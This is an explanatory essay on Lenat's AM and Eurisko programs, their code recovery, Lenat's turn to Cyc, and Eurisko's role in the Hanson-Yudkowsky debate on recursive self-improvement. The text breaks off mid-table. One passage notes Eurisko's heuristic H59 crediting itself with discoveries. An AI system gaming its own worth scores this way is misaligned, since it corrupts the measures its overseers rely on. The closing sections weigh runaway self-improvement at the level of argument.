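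This version was still unfinished in 1987. Haase received his doctorate in 1990 for *Invention and exploration in discovery*, with Marvin Minsky as his adviser. Few others took up the work. In a 2009 LessWrong discussion, *Let's reimplement EURISKO*, one participant was baffled that such a successful program had led to almost nothing and that nobody seemed to have argued it was a dead end.

### Closure

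Haase thought the close match between Lisp and mathematics explained only part of AM's success. He pointed out that multiplication was one edit away from AM's starting definitions, and the operation that lists a number's divisors was five edits away. An exhaustive search would have found both. He was more impressed that AM had defined numbers and primes as concepts and then used them to make further discoveries.

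Suppose a program has 100 concepts and one operation that combines any two of them. It can produce at most 10,000 combinations. If it can also combine the results with one another, the second round offers 100 million possibilities. That is far too many to examine one by one, but the program can only get beyond the first 10,000 by combining results.

Haase called this requirement closure, meaning that the concepts a program creates must be usable as inputs to the process that created them. The program therefore has to record each new concept explicitly, where its other heuristics can find it, and the concept has to be of a kind those heuristics can handle.

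One of AM's heuristics defined a new class when some but not most examples of one class also belonged to another. It could then look for overlaps between the new class and others. AM used this heuristic on the way to prime numbers. Haase argued that AM would have had nothing to build on if it had recorded the overlap between factorisations and pairs only as a statistic. Because primes became a class, another heuristic could restrict addition to primes, which led AM to Goldbach's conjecture.

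### Why AM used CANONIZE only once

CANONIZE, the operation that took AM from lists to numbers, broke the closure rule. When it was given the tests for equality and equal size, it had replaced every element of a list with T.

All lists can be grouped by size: the empty list, lists with one element, lists with two, and so on. AM never created a concept for any of these groups. It used (T T T) to represent the lists of three but kept no record of what (T T T) represented, so no other heuristic could examine the grouping or look for similar ones. Lenat made the connection himself when he named the result "Numbers".

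The second fault was in the code. According to Haase, CANONIZE could recognise only a handful of groupings, those produced by simple changes to a list such as reordering, adding, deleting or altering elements, although it was supposed to apply to any suitable pair of tests. It couldn't do anything with the numbers it had just created, because a bag of identical Ts had too little structure, and AM never used CANONIZE again.

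If Haase was right, the English description of CANONIZE made it sound much more general than it was. Ritchie and Hanna suspected the same of AM as a whole. Haase didn't explain how he knew what the code did, though he may have learned it from Lenat.

Cyrano's replacement turned the groups into concepts. The number three became the class of all lists with three elements. Operations on lists carried over to these classes. For instance, joining a list of two to a list of three always gives a list of five, so joining lists became addition. In principle, the program could then group numbers by their remainders after division by a fixed number, which leads to modular arithmetic, or sort pairs of numbers into groups that represent fractions.

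Haase expected Cyrano to find such things "when CYRANO makes sufficient progress", but his 1987 paper doesn't report that it did. His diagnosis of CANONIZE is convincing because it explains why AM used the operation only once. It is less certain that the lack of closure caused AM to stall in general. Putting the new version of CANONIZE into AM would have tested this directly, by showing whether AM kept going for longer.

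Closure also makes it harder to choose what to work on, because every new concept multiplies the possibilities. Cyrano had one rule for discarding bad groupings. It tried the grouping on a random sample and rejected it if the groups were so large and overlapping that they distinguished very little. Haase wrote that the program had not advanced far enough for him to learn more about how to choose.

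### HR, a second attempt at AM's problem

Other researchers also tried to do what AM had done. The brute-force operations that Dietterich cited against Lenat in 1987 came from Wei-Min Shen's program ARE. Simon Colton began HR in 1996 as a student in Edinburgh, intending it as a reconstruction of AM on clearer principles. *Adventures in Mathematical Reasoning* (2020), a memoir by someone who helped supervise him, concedes that HR ended up sharing little with AM except the problem and a two-letter name. (The letters stand for Hardy and Ramanujan.)

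HR represents each concept by a table of examples, and a small set of production rules turns existing tables into new ones. To reach prime numbers, it can start with a table that pairs each number with its divisors, count the divisors, and keep the numbers with exactly two. Whenever it makes a new concept, it checks for conjectures. For instance, it finds no prime in its table of square numbers, so it conjectures that no prime is a square. HR continues until it has exhausted the possibilities or completed a number of steps set by the user, according to *Discovery of Invariants through Automated Theory Formation*.

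This is a good design by Haase's standard, since HR's rules take tables as inputs and produce tables as outputs. But HR is not a test of AM, because Colton replaced both the heuristics and the Lisp definitions that Lenat and his critics argued about.

Lenat advised choosing fields that people have barely explored. Colton's supervisor gave him the same advice and told him to avoid number theory, which mathematicians had studied for thousands of years. Colton ignored the advice, and HR made several discoveries in number theory.

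### Learning what is interesting

AM and HR both relied on people to write down what makes a concept interesting. HR used simple measures, such as how few steps a concept took to build or how often later steps used it. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* describes an attempt to learn such a measure instead.

FERMAT is a system in the style of HR. It has nine rules for making definitions and four for making conjectures, and it passes the conjectures to a separate program that tries to prove or disprove them. A short Python program scores every new item for interestingness, and the scores guide what FERMAT does next.

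They then searched for better scoring programs by having a language model, GPT-4o-mini, write new versions based on the most successful earlier ones. In one method, EvoAbstract, a language model also extracted useful pieces from the good programs every eight rounds and added them to a library for later programs to use. FunSearch, an existing method, did the same search without the library.

A scoring program did well if it led FERMAT to ideas on a fixed list. For number theory, the researchers took 180 definitions, conjectures and theorems from a textbook. They made a similar list of 67 for a finite field, a number system with only 27 elements. This table gives the average number of listed items FERMAT found in a one-minute run:

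| Measure of interestingness | Starting from zero, "add one" and equality | Starting from basic arithmetic | Finite field |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random choice) | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| HR's best single measure (few construction steps) | 8.2 | 8.6 | 5.4 |
| HR's measures, equally weighted | 6.6 | 5.9 | 3.9 |
| GPT-4o, average of 64 attempts without evolution | 5.3 | 6.5 | 2.4 |
| FunSearch | 10.2 | 22.4 | 11.3 |
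| EvoAbstract | 9.6 | 24.0 | 9.8 |

The learned measures clearly beat the hand-written ones, most of all when FERMAT started from arithmetic. The library made little difference. EvoAbstract's small lead when starting from arithmetic is not convincing, because its four runs varied widely, and it came second on the other two tasks. The researchers found that the library helped early on but later made the new programs too similar.

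Even the best average covers only about 13 percent of the number theory list. FERMAT reached addition, multiplication and divisibility when it started from zero and "add one". When it started from arithmetic, it also reached powers and primes, but by then it had so many other concepts that it rarely did anything useful with primes. AM had a similar problem when its concepts outgrew its heuristics.

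The random baseline improves on the AM work, where Lenat gave only a rough figure for completely random choice. However, FERMAT was rewarded for finding known mathematics. This is a sensible way to compare measures, but it gives the search a target, which Lenat had tried to avoid. Every item on the list would also fail his strict test of novelty.

In *What makes a theorem interesting?*, Gangloff (2026) instead fitted a model to mathematicians' choices. The main data came from Mathlib, a large library of computer-checked mathematics whose contributors mark some theorems as main results. The model predicts these choices from features such as the length of a theorem's proof relative to its statement and the length of the chain of earlier results it depends on.

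Given one marked and one unmarked theorem from the same subfield, the model ranked the marked one higher 78 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A language model given only the theorems' statements did so 76 percent of the time, and combining the two raised the figure to 81 percent. Adding information about how often later theorems used a result didn't improve the predictions. Separate models for each subfield did no better than a single model, which suggests that much the same qualities matter across subfields.

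AM and Eurisko mainly produced definitions, so the weaker results on definitions are more relevant to them. The model was much worse at recognising important definitions, scoring 61 percent, and the language model scored only 55 percent. The best predictor, at 68 percent, was how much other mathematics later used the definition. This gives some support to Eurisko's practice of adjusting a concept's Worth after trying it out.

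The method was also weak at choosing between close variants of a theorem. Gangloff mixed real theorems with altered versions written by a language model. Without clues from the surrounding text, the method picked the real one in 33 percent of groups, against 21 percent for random choice. This small advantage mostly disappeared with unfamiliar kinds of alteration. AM faced a similar choice whenever it made several small edits to the same definition. Gangloff has not yet used the method to guide a discovery program, so how much it would help one is unknown.

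### How the code turned up

Lenat was open with AM's code at first. His thesis listed the program's files and their directory on SUMEX, a Stanford computer. "So if you want to steal AM, take all four files!" he wrote. He never released Eurisko's source. When people asked him in recent decades, he replied that he had kept no copy of either program.

On 24 November 2023, less than three months after Lenat's death, White_Flame was discussing this contrast with another programmer online. By White_Flame's account, searching for a program with a name like "AM" had always been hopeless. This time White_Flame searched for the file names in the thesis, TOP6, CON6 and UTIL6, and found Lenat's old directories in SAILDART, the Stanford laboratory's archive. The directories contained files for AM, Eurisko and Traveller, and an index Lenat had made.

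Earlier searches had missed the files, which were in an archive of the computer at Lenat's old laboratory, because a password protected them while he was alive. Lenat may have been sincere in saying he had no copy, since he may not have thought of the archive. But for decades, other researchers couldn't examine either program there without his permission.

AM was never quite as lost as Eurisko. Stanford's library holds a December 1975 printout of AM's code, catalogued as Lenat's *AM coding in Interlisp* (1975), among the papers of his colleague Edward Feigenbaum. White_Flame also knew of AM material in papers collected by Herbert Stoyan, a historian of Lisp, but found no sign of Eurisko there.

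### Which versions survived

White_Flame published the AM files as *Douglas Lenat's AM from SAIL archives circa 1977*. They are close to the program in the thesis but probably not identical. At some point Lenat split TOP6 into two files. The published copy of CON6, which presumably holds the concepts, is much newer than the rest. The archive also has older versions, and White_Flame warns that AM may need one of them to work.

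This matters for anyone who wants to use the files to settle the dispute over AM. If a rule from the thesis is missing from the newest CON6, Lenat may simply have removed it later. The 1975 printout could help because it predates the thesis by about seven months. A rule that appears in both the printout and the later files was probably in the program in 1976.

The surviving Eurisko source code is harder to date. Lenat was still using his Stanford directory in early 1982, when he had a copy of the draft Traveller rules there, but he did much of his later work on Xerox's Lisp machines. On those machines, a programmer could save the entire memory of a running session as a single file. Many of the units that Eurisko created overnight, with their Worth scores and histories, may have existed only in such files, and none of the files seems to have been found. If they are lost, the surviving code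 is closer to the program Lenat started with than to Eurisko after 1,300 hours of Traveller.

It is also unclear whether the Traveller material is complete. White_Flame found Traveller files but reported that they were mixed with others and would take more work to sort out. White_Flame said the code "certainly looks like it might be complete" before anyone had run it. In 2024, a post in *Eurisko lives*, a discussion among Traveller players, said the people working on the code had promised to release the Traveller part later.

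### Running the program and reproducing its results

A programmer known as seveno4 got the Eurisko files to run in Medley Interlisp "with almost no changes", in White_Flame's words. Medley is a later form of the Lisp system that Xerox used on its machines. Volunteers, including some of Medley's original developers, maintain it, adapt it to modern computers and restore old programs written for it (Sengul 2024).

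Anyone can now download Lenat's program from seveno4's page, compile it and start it with the command (Eurisko). A number from 0 to 100 controls how much it prints. The page has instructions for stopping the program but doesn't include any output or list any concept or heuristic that the program found.

Getting the old software to run suggests that no essential part of the main program is missing, but it doesn't confirm Lenat's reports. A program can start, work through its agenda and print messages without doing what its author described. Nobody seems to have published a run of Eurisko that reproduces one of Lenat's results, or any run of the recovered AM.

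Work on other early programs shows what a reproduction would involve. *Executable Archaeology* (2026) describes the revival of the Logic Theorist, which Allen Newell and Herbert Simon brought to a workshop on artificial intelligence in 1956. The original proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a work on the foundations of mathematics. The revived version proved 16 of the 23 it attempted. Although the match is incomplete, readers can compare the revived program with the historical record theorem by theorem.

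*Executable Archaeology of Programs That Model Programming* (2026) covers two programs that wrote or edited code, the Heuristic Compiler of 1961 and KBEmacs of 1984. The researchers found a listing for the Heuristic Compiler in Simon's papers. They debugged both programs until their output matched the historical accounts.

The easiest Eurisko result to reproduce is probably the experiment that applied H13 to itself, provided the recovered code includes H13, because it doesn't need human opponents or a lost memory file. A new run might not produce exactly 298 variants, but most should be useless and perhaps a couple promising. Someone could then add the four heuristics that Lenat kept, check whether the number of variants falls to about 39, and try the same heuristics on a different problem.

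Reproducing the Traveller fleets would be much harder, because even with all the files, a new run would lack Lenat's morning reviews.

A programmer could answer some questions by reading AM's code without running it, such as how many separate rules it contains, what counted as "structurally similar", and whether CANONIZE was as narrow as Haase claimed. Eurisko's code might show what Lenat put in the protected area after H59 began crediting itself with discoveries.

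## Why Lenat turned to Cyc

In 1984, Lenat joined the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a research consortium of American companies in Austin, Texas. There he started a project to enter everyday knowledge into a computer by hand, instead of continuing to extend Eurisko. He called it Cyc, after "encyclopedia", and worked on it for the rest of his life. His main reason was that AM and Eurisko had started with too little knowledge to learn much more.

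### What each new field cost

Eurisko could reuse its general heuristics in a new field, but it usually needed a new set of facts. Traveller took about 70 pages of hand-written units, and the chip team spent months finding a good way to describe a device.

Eurisko contained very little knowledge outside the fields it had worked on, so it had few sources for analogies and often could not recognise an absurd result. For example, it designed a memory cell that worked only on a Möbius strip. A program that could apply the fact that opposite edges of a flat object don't touch might have rejected the design at once.

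### The argument for knowledge first

Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) set out the plan for the project in *CYC*. They argued that people mostly learn a new thing by finding something similar that they already know and noting the differences. Lenat had built parts of Eurisko this way. For example, he made the unit for the energy gun by editing the one for the nuclear missile. The more units a program contains, the better the chance that one is a close match, so each new unit should take less work to add.

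Lenat and his colleagues wanted Cyc to suggest what to copy and to do some of the editing. Suppose Cyc contained an analogy between medicine and warfare, and a rule about using infiltrators to undermine an enemy from within. It could then propose a medical version of the rule.

Two years later Lenat made a more general case with Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford colleague who had pioneered expert systems. Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987), in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, argued roughly as follows:

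1. Skill at a difficult task comes mainly from specific knowledge about it. Dendral, a program that works out the structure of molecules, had about 43 million candidates for one compound when it used only the limits of three-dimensional space. With four further kinds of chemical knowledge, it had one.
2. Specific knowledge runs out in unexpected situations. People then fall back on more general knowledge, or on an analogy with something remote. A program without either might diagnose measles in a rusty car because it has reddish spots.
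3. Learning is also a task, so it depends on knowledge too. A program that contains very little will struggle to tell which of its new generalisations are useful.
4. AM and Eurisko probably had enough methods, but they started with too few facts. Lenat and Feigenbaum compared them to a campfire too small and too far from the trees to start a major blaze.
5. People therefore have to enter a broad base of knowledge by hand, until the program can learn faster than they can type.

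The last step assumes that a program learns faster as it knows more. Suppose, for illustration, that a team enters 100,000 facts a year, and each year the program can learn new facts equal to 5 percent of those it already has. With 20,000 facts, it learns only 1,000 more. With 2 million, it learns 100,000, as many as the team enters, and after that it learns more than the team enters. But if something else limits learning, such as a poor test of which findings are valuable, the program will still depend on people to enter facts, even when it has 2 million.

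Lenat and Feigenbaum considered the objection that babies seem to learn from nothing. They replied that evolution has already prepared the brain and the senses for the things worth learning. They thought the evidence for the importance of specific knowledge was overwhelming and the evidence for breadth was strong, but they claimed only "a moderate basis" for the plan to move from hand entry to learning.

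### Does the argument fit Eurisko?

The weakest step is the one about AM and Eurisko, because Lenat never reported giving Eurisko more general knowledge and measuring whether it learned faster. His diagnosis had also changed. In 1983 and 1984, he blamed much of the problem on representation and proposed new slots as the remedy. By 1987, he and Feigenbaum wrote that they had *hoped* the limit was the need for new representations, but that it was the lack of everyday knowledge.

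The diagnosis fits some of Eurisko's failures better than others. With everyday knowledge, Eurisko might well have caught the Möbius strip, but such knowledge would have done little about the useless variants of H13, because knowing that water flows downhill doesn't help a program recognize that two versions of a rule are equivalent. Lenat and Brown's explanation seems to fit those variants better.

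It is also unclear how much work everyday knowledge would have saved Lenat in a new field. He would still have had to enter the armour tables of Traveller, for example, because they are not common sense. A program that understood English well enough to read the rulebook could have saved him weeks of typing, but reading was a later stage of the plan.

### Common sense and the Traveller fleet

Lenat had said that Eurisko's lack of common sense helped it in Traveller because it had few preconceptions about fleets. A year or so later, he was organising his career around giving computers common sense.

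The two positions are mostly compatible. In Traveller, Eurisko could test a ridiculous fleet in a simulated battle within a few minutes, while knowledge of real navies misled the human players. Most subjects have no such simulator, so a program working on them needs another way to discard bad ideas before anyone spends time or money on them. Even in Traveller, Lenat supplied some common sense in his morning reviews.

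The analogies that Cyc was meant to supply could also have been misleading. "A fleet battle is like a naval battle" is the sort of link it would have made. Lenat and colleagues warned that an analogy such as "nuclear weapons are like conventional weapons" could help in one situation and be a fatal trap in a very similar one.

Cyc later partly solved this by storing each statement with the contexts in which it holds. For example, it can name several Jedi in the context of *Star Wars* but none in the real world. A discovery program could, in principle, have worked in a Traveller context that left out the assumptions about real ships. But someone would have had to decide which assumptions to leave out, and they are hard to spot in advance.

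### Other explanations for the move

Lenat's stated reason for turning to Cyc is compatible with the most obvious rival explanation, that he was disappointed with Eurisko's results. He wanted to explain the poor results, and he attributed them to a shortage of knowledge. He and Feigenbaum wrote that a shortage of starting knowledge had "ultimately doomed AM and Eurisko", which suggests they were disappointed.

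Money also mattered. In 1985 Lenat and his colleagues wrote that they could not have attempted the project without, among other things, funding for a decade-long effort. MCC could provide that funding, and far more staff than a university group could. The timing suggests that the opportunity drew him away. In his 1983 papers he was still looking forward to the next Traveller tournament and planning to concentrate on chips.

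Most likely, Eurisko's results persuaded Lenat that he needed a much larger base of knowledge, and MCC's offer determined when he started and on what scale. He and several colleagues had already begun analysing encyclopedia articles for a 1983 paper on expert systems with encyclopedic knowledge. MCC was taking shape at about that time, however, so the dates don't completely rule out its money as the source of the idea.

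### What Lenat's team entered

The team planned to start with about 400 encyclopedia articles, each of a different type, and then cover the other 30,000 or so by copying and editing. They estimated that the whole job would take 150 person-years at one paragraph per person per day.

The Cyc team was more interested in what an article's writer assumed every reader knew than in what the article stated. One article explained that people use coke, a fuel made from coal, to extract metal from ore. It didn't mention that the metal must be worth more than the coke and the ore, since otherwise nobody would bother. The team tried to enter facts like that in their most general form. Here, the general fact was that industrial processes usually produce something more valuable than what goes into them.

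An inference engine, a program that derives conclusions from stored statements, would then apply the facts. In one example, under a medical rule, a patient has a symptom if they say yes when the doctor asks about it. Cyc could use general facts about communication and memory to work out when this rule would fail, such as when the patient misunderstood the question, misremembered or lied. Whoever wrote the rule wouldn't have to think of these exceptions.

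Early Cyc looked a lot like Eurisko. It stored concepts in records with slots, gave the slots records of their own, and noted who had created each record. Lenat (1995), in a later article also titled *CYC*, explained that slots were awkward for statements about what someone believes and for statements that relate three things, such as "Austin is between Dallas and San Antonio". The team therefore moved to a form of mathematical logic, which made Cyc more expressive. But Eurisko's method depended on small edits to short slots, so it would have needed adapting before it could work on the new statements.

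### The plan to add discovery

Lenat is often said to have intended to connect Cyc to Eurisko eventually. His papers from the 1980s support a looser version of this. In 1985 he and his colleagues suggested running Cyc overnight to look for interesting analogies, "as was done for Eurisko", and they listed "autonomous design-discovery engines" among the products that might follow if the project succeeded. In 1987 discovery became the last of three stages:

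1. People enter a broad base of knowledge by hand, which takes about a decade.
2. The program learns mainly by reading and by talking with people, which takes about another decade.
3. Once it reaches the limits of human knowledge, it has nobody left to learn from and has to make discoveries through its own research.

Nobody seems to have published a run of Eurisko, or of a similar discovery program, on Cyc's knowledge base. By 1995 Lenat was writing about uses for Cyc such as searching for information, finding errors in databases and making characters in games more believable. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) doesn't mention Eurisko, and describes Cyc as a system that answers questions and generally doesn't explore on its own.

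The closest thing to discovery in their paper is a project with the Cleveland Clinic. Statistical analysis of patients' DNA had produced many links between mutations and diseases, most of them probably meaningless. Cyc looked for a chain of causes that could explain each link. One chain led from a mutation to early osteoporosis in about ten steps. An intermediate step predicted that the patient would also have slightly raised vitamin D levels, which researchers could check.

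This separates promising ideas from poor ones, which is one of the jobs Lenat had wanted broad knowledge to do. But the ideas themselves came from the data. Lenat and Marcus reported that Cyc could explain a given link exponentially faster than it could propose causal chains without guidance. Proposing chains without guidance is closer to what AM and Eurisko did.

Cyc's staff also took over work that Lenat had once wanted Eurisko to do. Cyc's general method for proving theorems was far too slow, and the team eventually switched it off after it failed to finish in over a million consecutive attempts. By 2023 Cyc relied on more than 1,100 specialised reasoning methods instead. When Cyc was too slow at a new task, the team often showed its steps to experts, asked how they avoided such long chains of reasoning, and wrote a new method from the answers.

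### Did hand entry lead to learning?

The main objection to Cyc is that entering facts by hand may produce only a very large collection of hand-entered facts. Lenat's own forecasts make it possible to check. The reported figures in this table are from Liu's *Cyc*, a critical history of the project from 2025:

| | Forecast in 1987 | Reported after 40 years |
|---|---|---|
| Work | About 200 person-years | 2,000 person-years |
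| Cost | $50 million | $200 million |
| Time | About 10 years | 40 years |
| Size | Under 1 million records | 30 million rules |

Lenat's 1995 article provides a better test than the sizes, which aren't directly comparable because one record can hold many facts. He wrote that the plan had been to enter a million general statements by hand and then, starting in the mid-1990s, have the program collect more by reading and learning. Cyc had about a million statements by then, yet in 2023 Lenat and Marcus described tens of millions entered by hand. Software had sped up the work, but people still checked each statement before it went in.

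The threshold may be higher than Lenat thought, but if every missed threshold is taken to mean only that the program needs more facts, no result could count against the theory. In 1987 Lenat and Feigenbaum insisted that experiments in artificial intelligence must be able to prove the researchers wrong.

Liu concludes that Cyc failed to reach intellectual maturity and that there is no evidence of its general intelligence. The missed forecasts are good evidence for the first claim. The second is harder to judge from outside, because Cycorp, which took over the project in the mid-1990s, kept most of its work private. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) describes a lukewarm reception for Cyc outside the company and suggests Cyc's closed nature as a possible reason. Cyc did have practical uses, though these don't show that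 it could learn by itself. MIT Technology Review, in *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016), reported that a company called Lucid was using it to help find patients for clinical studies.

One of Lenat's replies to the objection was that Cyc could infer many more facts than people entered. Recording separately that no mouse is a moose, and so on for every pair of the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing, would take about 100 million statements. Cyc instead used the standard biological classification and one rule, that two groups don't overlap unless one is part of the other. This stores knowledge very efficiently, but all the conclusions were already implied by what people had entered.

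Lenat also argued that there was no alternative. In 1995 he wrote that "learning occurs at the fringe of what one already knows". In his example, "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", "they" means the police, but it means the demonstrators if "feared" is changed to "advocated". A reader needs to know something about police and demonstrators to see this, so a program can't get its first knowledge by reading. Lenat added that statistics about which words occur together would not solve the problem. He recalled starting Cyc in 1984 "knowing we had little chance of success", because he saw no other way.

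Large language models are strong evidence against this, because they handle such sentences easily after learning from statistical patterns in text, without a hand-built base of facts. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, wholeheartedly agreed with Lenat that an AI needs a lot of knowledge about the world, but treated how to encode it as a separate question. Language models suggest that Lenat was right about this need, but that it can be met without entering the knowledge by hand.

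Lenat and Marcus replied that language models produce plausible answers that aren't always correct, and can't reliably explain their reasoning. In one of their examples, ChatGPT said that Romeo commits suicide at the end of the play, then said there was no way to know whether he dies in it. Errors by chatbots from early 2023 are a poor guide to later models. The point about reasoning is stronger, since Cyc can list every step and the source of every fact. That is a reason to trust Cyc's answers, but it doesn't show that hand-entered knowledge leads to learning.

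Lenat and Marcus also proposed using language models to reduce the need to enter knowledge by hand. A model would translate ordinary sentences into Cyc's logical language, and Cyc would repair the translation and check it against its existing knowledge. When the Cyc team asked GPT-3 to translate a question about whether someone had touched a blue object in Paris on a certain date, the translation mistakenly identified the date as what touched the object. Lenat and Marcus thought that repairing even a garbled translation might take less work than starting from English alone, but they reported no large-scale trial.

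In *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI*, Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025) write that the goal of building a resource like Cyc persists in the field, and they propose a new attempt.

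## Eurisko in arguments about recursive self-improvement

Eurisko could revise the heuristics it used to revise heuristics. That made it an early attempt at recursive self-improvement, in which a system's improvements to itself make it better at improving itself further. Some people expect this process to speed up until an AI system far surpasses human ability, perhaps within weeks. Others expect each round to achieve less than the one before. People on both sides have cited Eurisko.

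The best-known exchange took place in late 2008, when the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, debated the subject in a series of blog posts. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. "Foom" was their word for a very fast rise in the abilities of one AI system.

### Why Yudkowsky thought Eurisko stalled

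Yudkowsky (2008), in *Recursion, Magic*, began with a self-improvement loop whose gains soon shrink. An optimising compiler translates programs into a form that runs faster. It can also optimise its own code, but this normally helps only once, because the faster compiler still makes the same optimisations. Yudkowsky then supposed that the compiler never has time to finish looking for optimisations, so a faster version finds more of them. If the first pass makes the compiler 20 percent faster, the new version gets 20 percent more done, and the next is 24 percent faster than the original. The one after that is 24.8 percent faster, and the total gain never exceeds 25 percent.

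Eurisko interested Yudkowsky because it could change its methods as well as its speed. He wrote that, as far as he knew, it might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built. He considered it more recursive than humans or natural selection in the sense that it could alter the rules that produced its own changes. People can improve their tools and scientific methods, but they can't rewrite the circuits of their brains.

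Eurisko's improvements to itself did not lead to enough new ones. Yudkowsky pointed out that the changes were either blind, like mutations in evolution, or came from a heuristic's simple procedure. He thought Eurisko lacked "insight", meaning knowledge about the structure of a search that lets a person skip most of the search. His example was calculus, which makes many physics problems much easier.

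Eurisko's work on H12 fits this account well. The program loosened a quick filter, found that the new version was useless, and wrote rules against repeating the mistake. Someone who understands what a filter is for could have predicted that letting more cases through to the same full test would achieve nothing.

But "insight" mostly describes what was missing, and Yudkowsky didn't explain how anyone could have added it to Eurisko. He also wrote that the program "ran out of steam", which suggests that someone measured a decline. Lenat published no such measurement, but he later tried to explain why the program had stalled, so there is little doubt that it did.

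### Should Lenat have expected a runaway?

Yudkowsky also thought that Lenat should have allowed for some chance of a runaway when he first started Eurisko. Later discussions give Yudkowsky's figure as 5 percent.

The case for a figure like that is that few people, if any, had run a program that could rewrite its own rules for rewriting rules, and nobody had a theory of how one would behave. Critics of the figure reply that Eurisko's computers were slow and its heuristics very limited. Lenat knew both facts, but without a theory he couldn't know whether they were enough to prevent runaway self-improvement.

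Lenat's early failures are better evidence against the 5 percent estimate than the absence of a runaway, which would be expected 19 times out of 20 even if the estimate were right. His first attempts to make heuristics work on one another repeatedly gave terrible results, and each failure was a reason to lower the estimate. Five percent is therefore easier to defend for the first run than for the Traveller runs several years later.

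### Hanson's answer

In the debate, Hanson mainly objected to the idea that one AI system or one small team could get far ahead of everyone else. He thought progress comes mainly from many small improvements, which accumulate across a large community and leak from one group to another.

His test case was Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. The team produced a working hypertext system and demonstrated it, together with the mouse and video conferencing, in 1968. Despite this head start, the tools didn't make the team radically more productive, even at improving the tools themselves. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s.

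Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop did not affect most of the work. Suppose Engelbart expected easier editing to make writers 20 percent more productive, but struggling with a typewriter took up only a tenth as much of their work as he thought. The gain would then be 2 percent, because the computer doesn't help with the thinking that produces good sentences. By the same reasoning, better rules for proposing changes could speed up only part of Eurisko's work, and Lenat still had to describe each new field and review the results.

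Hanson complained that Yudkowsky had speculated about why Eurisko stalled and ignored Lenat's own explanation that the program knew too little. Hanson found this explanation plausible. In a later post, he argued that anyone who admires Eurisko as much as Yudkowsky did has good reason to take seriously Lenat's conclusion from it that architecture is overrated. If Lenat was right, a sudden rise driven by a better architecture becomes less likely.

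Hanson and Yudkowsky had had this argument ten years earlier on a mailing list. In September 1998 Yudkowsky listed Eurisko among a handful of "big wins" in a history of AI that otherwise consisted of failures. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, answered that if a few big insights accounted for most progress, they would fit on one page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good at AI as anyone else. He added that Lenat had drawn the opposite lesson from Eurisko, namely that researchers had found most of the big wins and now had to collect many small pieces of knowledge.

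Yudkowsky (1998), in *Re: Singularity*, replied the same day: "Lenat's wrong." He argued that a big insight may be hard to pass on, since the idea behind general relativity fits in two sentences but can take years to understand. He also pointed out that Lenat had succeeded with one big insight in Eurisko and then failed with many small ones in Cyc.

That is a fair reply to the argument about the single page, but Cyc's failure doesn't show what Eurisko lacked. A program can stall because it lacks knowledge even if typing in facts is a poor way to supply it. Lenat's opinion, which Hanson also appeals to, deserves attention because Lenat had watched Eurisko run for years, but his diagnosis had changed more than once, which weakens the appeal.

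Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed less about Eurisko than it seems, because Yudkowsky defined insight as a kind of knowledge. Both thought Eurisko knew too little to choose its changes well. Hanson, following Lenat, thought it mostly needed many facts, while Yudkowsky thought it needed general principles from which it could work out the specific facts.

Hanson later compared a mind to a city, which works because of many details that depend on one another. Nobody understands New York well enough to redesign it all at once, so it improves gradually. Eurisko's failed attempts to rewrite its control code roughly fit this comparison, but they also fit an explanation closer to Yudkowsky's view, that the program did not understand the code.

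### Two inferences from the stall

One commenter on *Recursion, Magic* drew a much stronger conclusion than Yudkowsky had, that all insights eventually "bottom out" as Eurisko did. Written out in full, the argument that such loops fade is roughly this:

1. Eurisko could edit its own heuristics, including the ones that wrote new heuristics.
2. It ran for well over a thousand hours, with regular help from its author.
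3. Its improvements still led to too few new ones to keep it going.
4. Other programs that edit their own methods will probably behave in the same way.
5. So self-improvement of this kind tends to fade.

The first three steps are reasonably secure, and they show that the ability to edit one's own methods doesn't guarantee runaway self-improvement. Yudkowsky agreed with that much, writing that Lenat's experiment had shown it was a little harder than that to destroy the world. The fourth step is weak because it generalises from a single program that had little knowledge and ran on the computers of around 1980.

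People who expect a runaway can answer that Eurisko's loop was too shallow to test their claim:

1. The claim is about systems that get better at producing and testing improvements to themselves.
2. Eurisko produced its changes by mutation and simple rules, and these stayed much as Lenat had designed them.
3. When it tried to rewrite its control code it caused bugs, and Lenat did much of the testing himself.
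4. So Eurisko never had the kind of loop the claim is about, and its stall is no evidence against the claim.

This is slightly overstated. The four heuristics that Lenat kept from the first H13 run made the second run about four times as fast, which improved how Eurisko produced changes. Because Eurisko had only a weak version of the self-improvement loop, its stall is limited evidence about recursive self-improvement.

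No result can count against the prediction if its defenders decide afterwards that any program that stalls was not recursive enough. Hanson raised a related point when he asked why Yudkowsky reserved the word "recursive" for changes to a mind's architecture, since writing and farming had also widened the range of things people could improve.

Yudkowsky's answer was to separate five levels:

- the process that builds a mind
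- the mind's basic algorithms
- its knowledge about how to make discoveries
- its ordinary knowledge
- the particular problem it is working on

A change near the top affects everything below it. In this scheme, Eurisko's heuristics about heuristics belong to the third level. The program rarely made useful changes to the second, and Lenat remained in charge of the first. The distinction between levels is reasonable, but it helps settle the dispute only if people decide before an experiment which levels a system must change.

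If the shallow-loop argument is right, it removes one piece of evidence against runaway self-improvement, but it gives no reason to think that a deeper loop would succeed.

### A simple model of the loop

Yudkowsky described the difference between the two outcomes with k, a number from nuclear physics. In a reactor, k is the average number of further neutrons each neutron leads to. Here it can stand for the average number of further improvements each improvement leads to.

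Suppose a program starts with 100 improvements. They lead to 100k more, which lead to 100k² more, and so on. The total is

100 × (1 + k + k² + k³ + …)

If k is below 1, this adds up to at most 100 ÷ (1 − k), however long the program runs. If k is 1 or more, the total grows without limit.

| k | New improvements in round 10 | New improvements in round 50 | Total if the process never stops |
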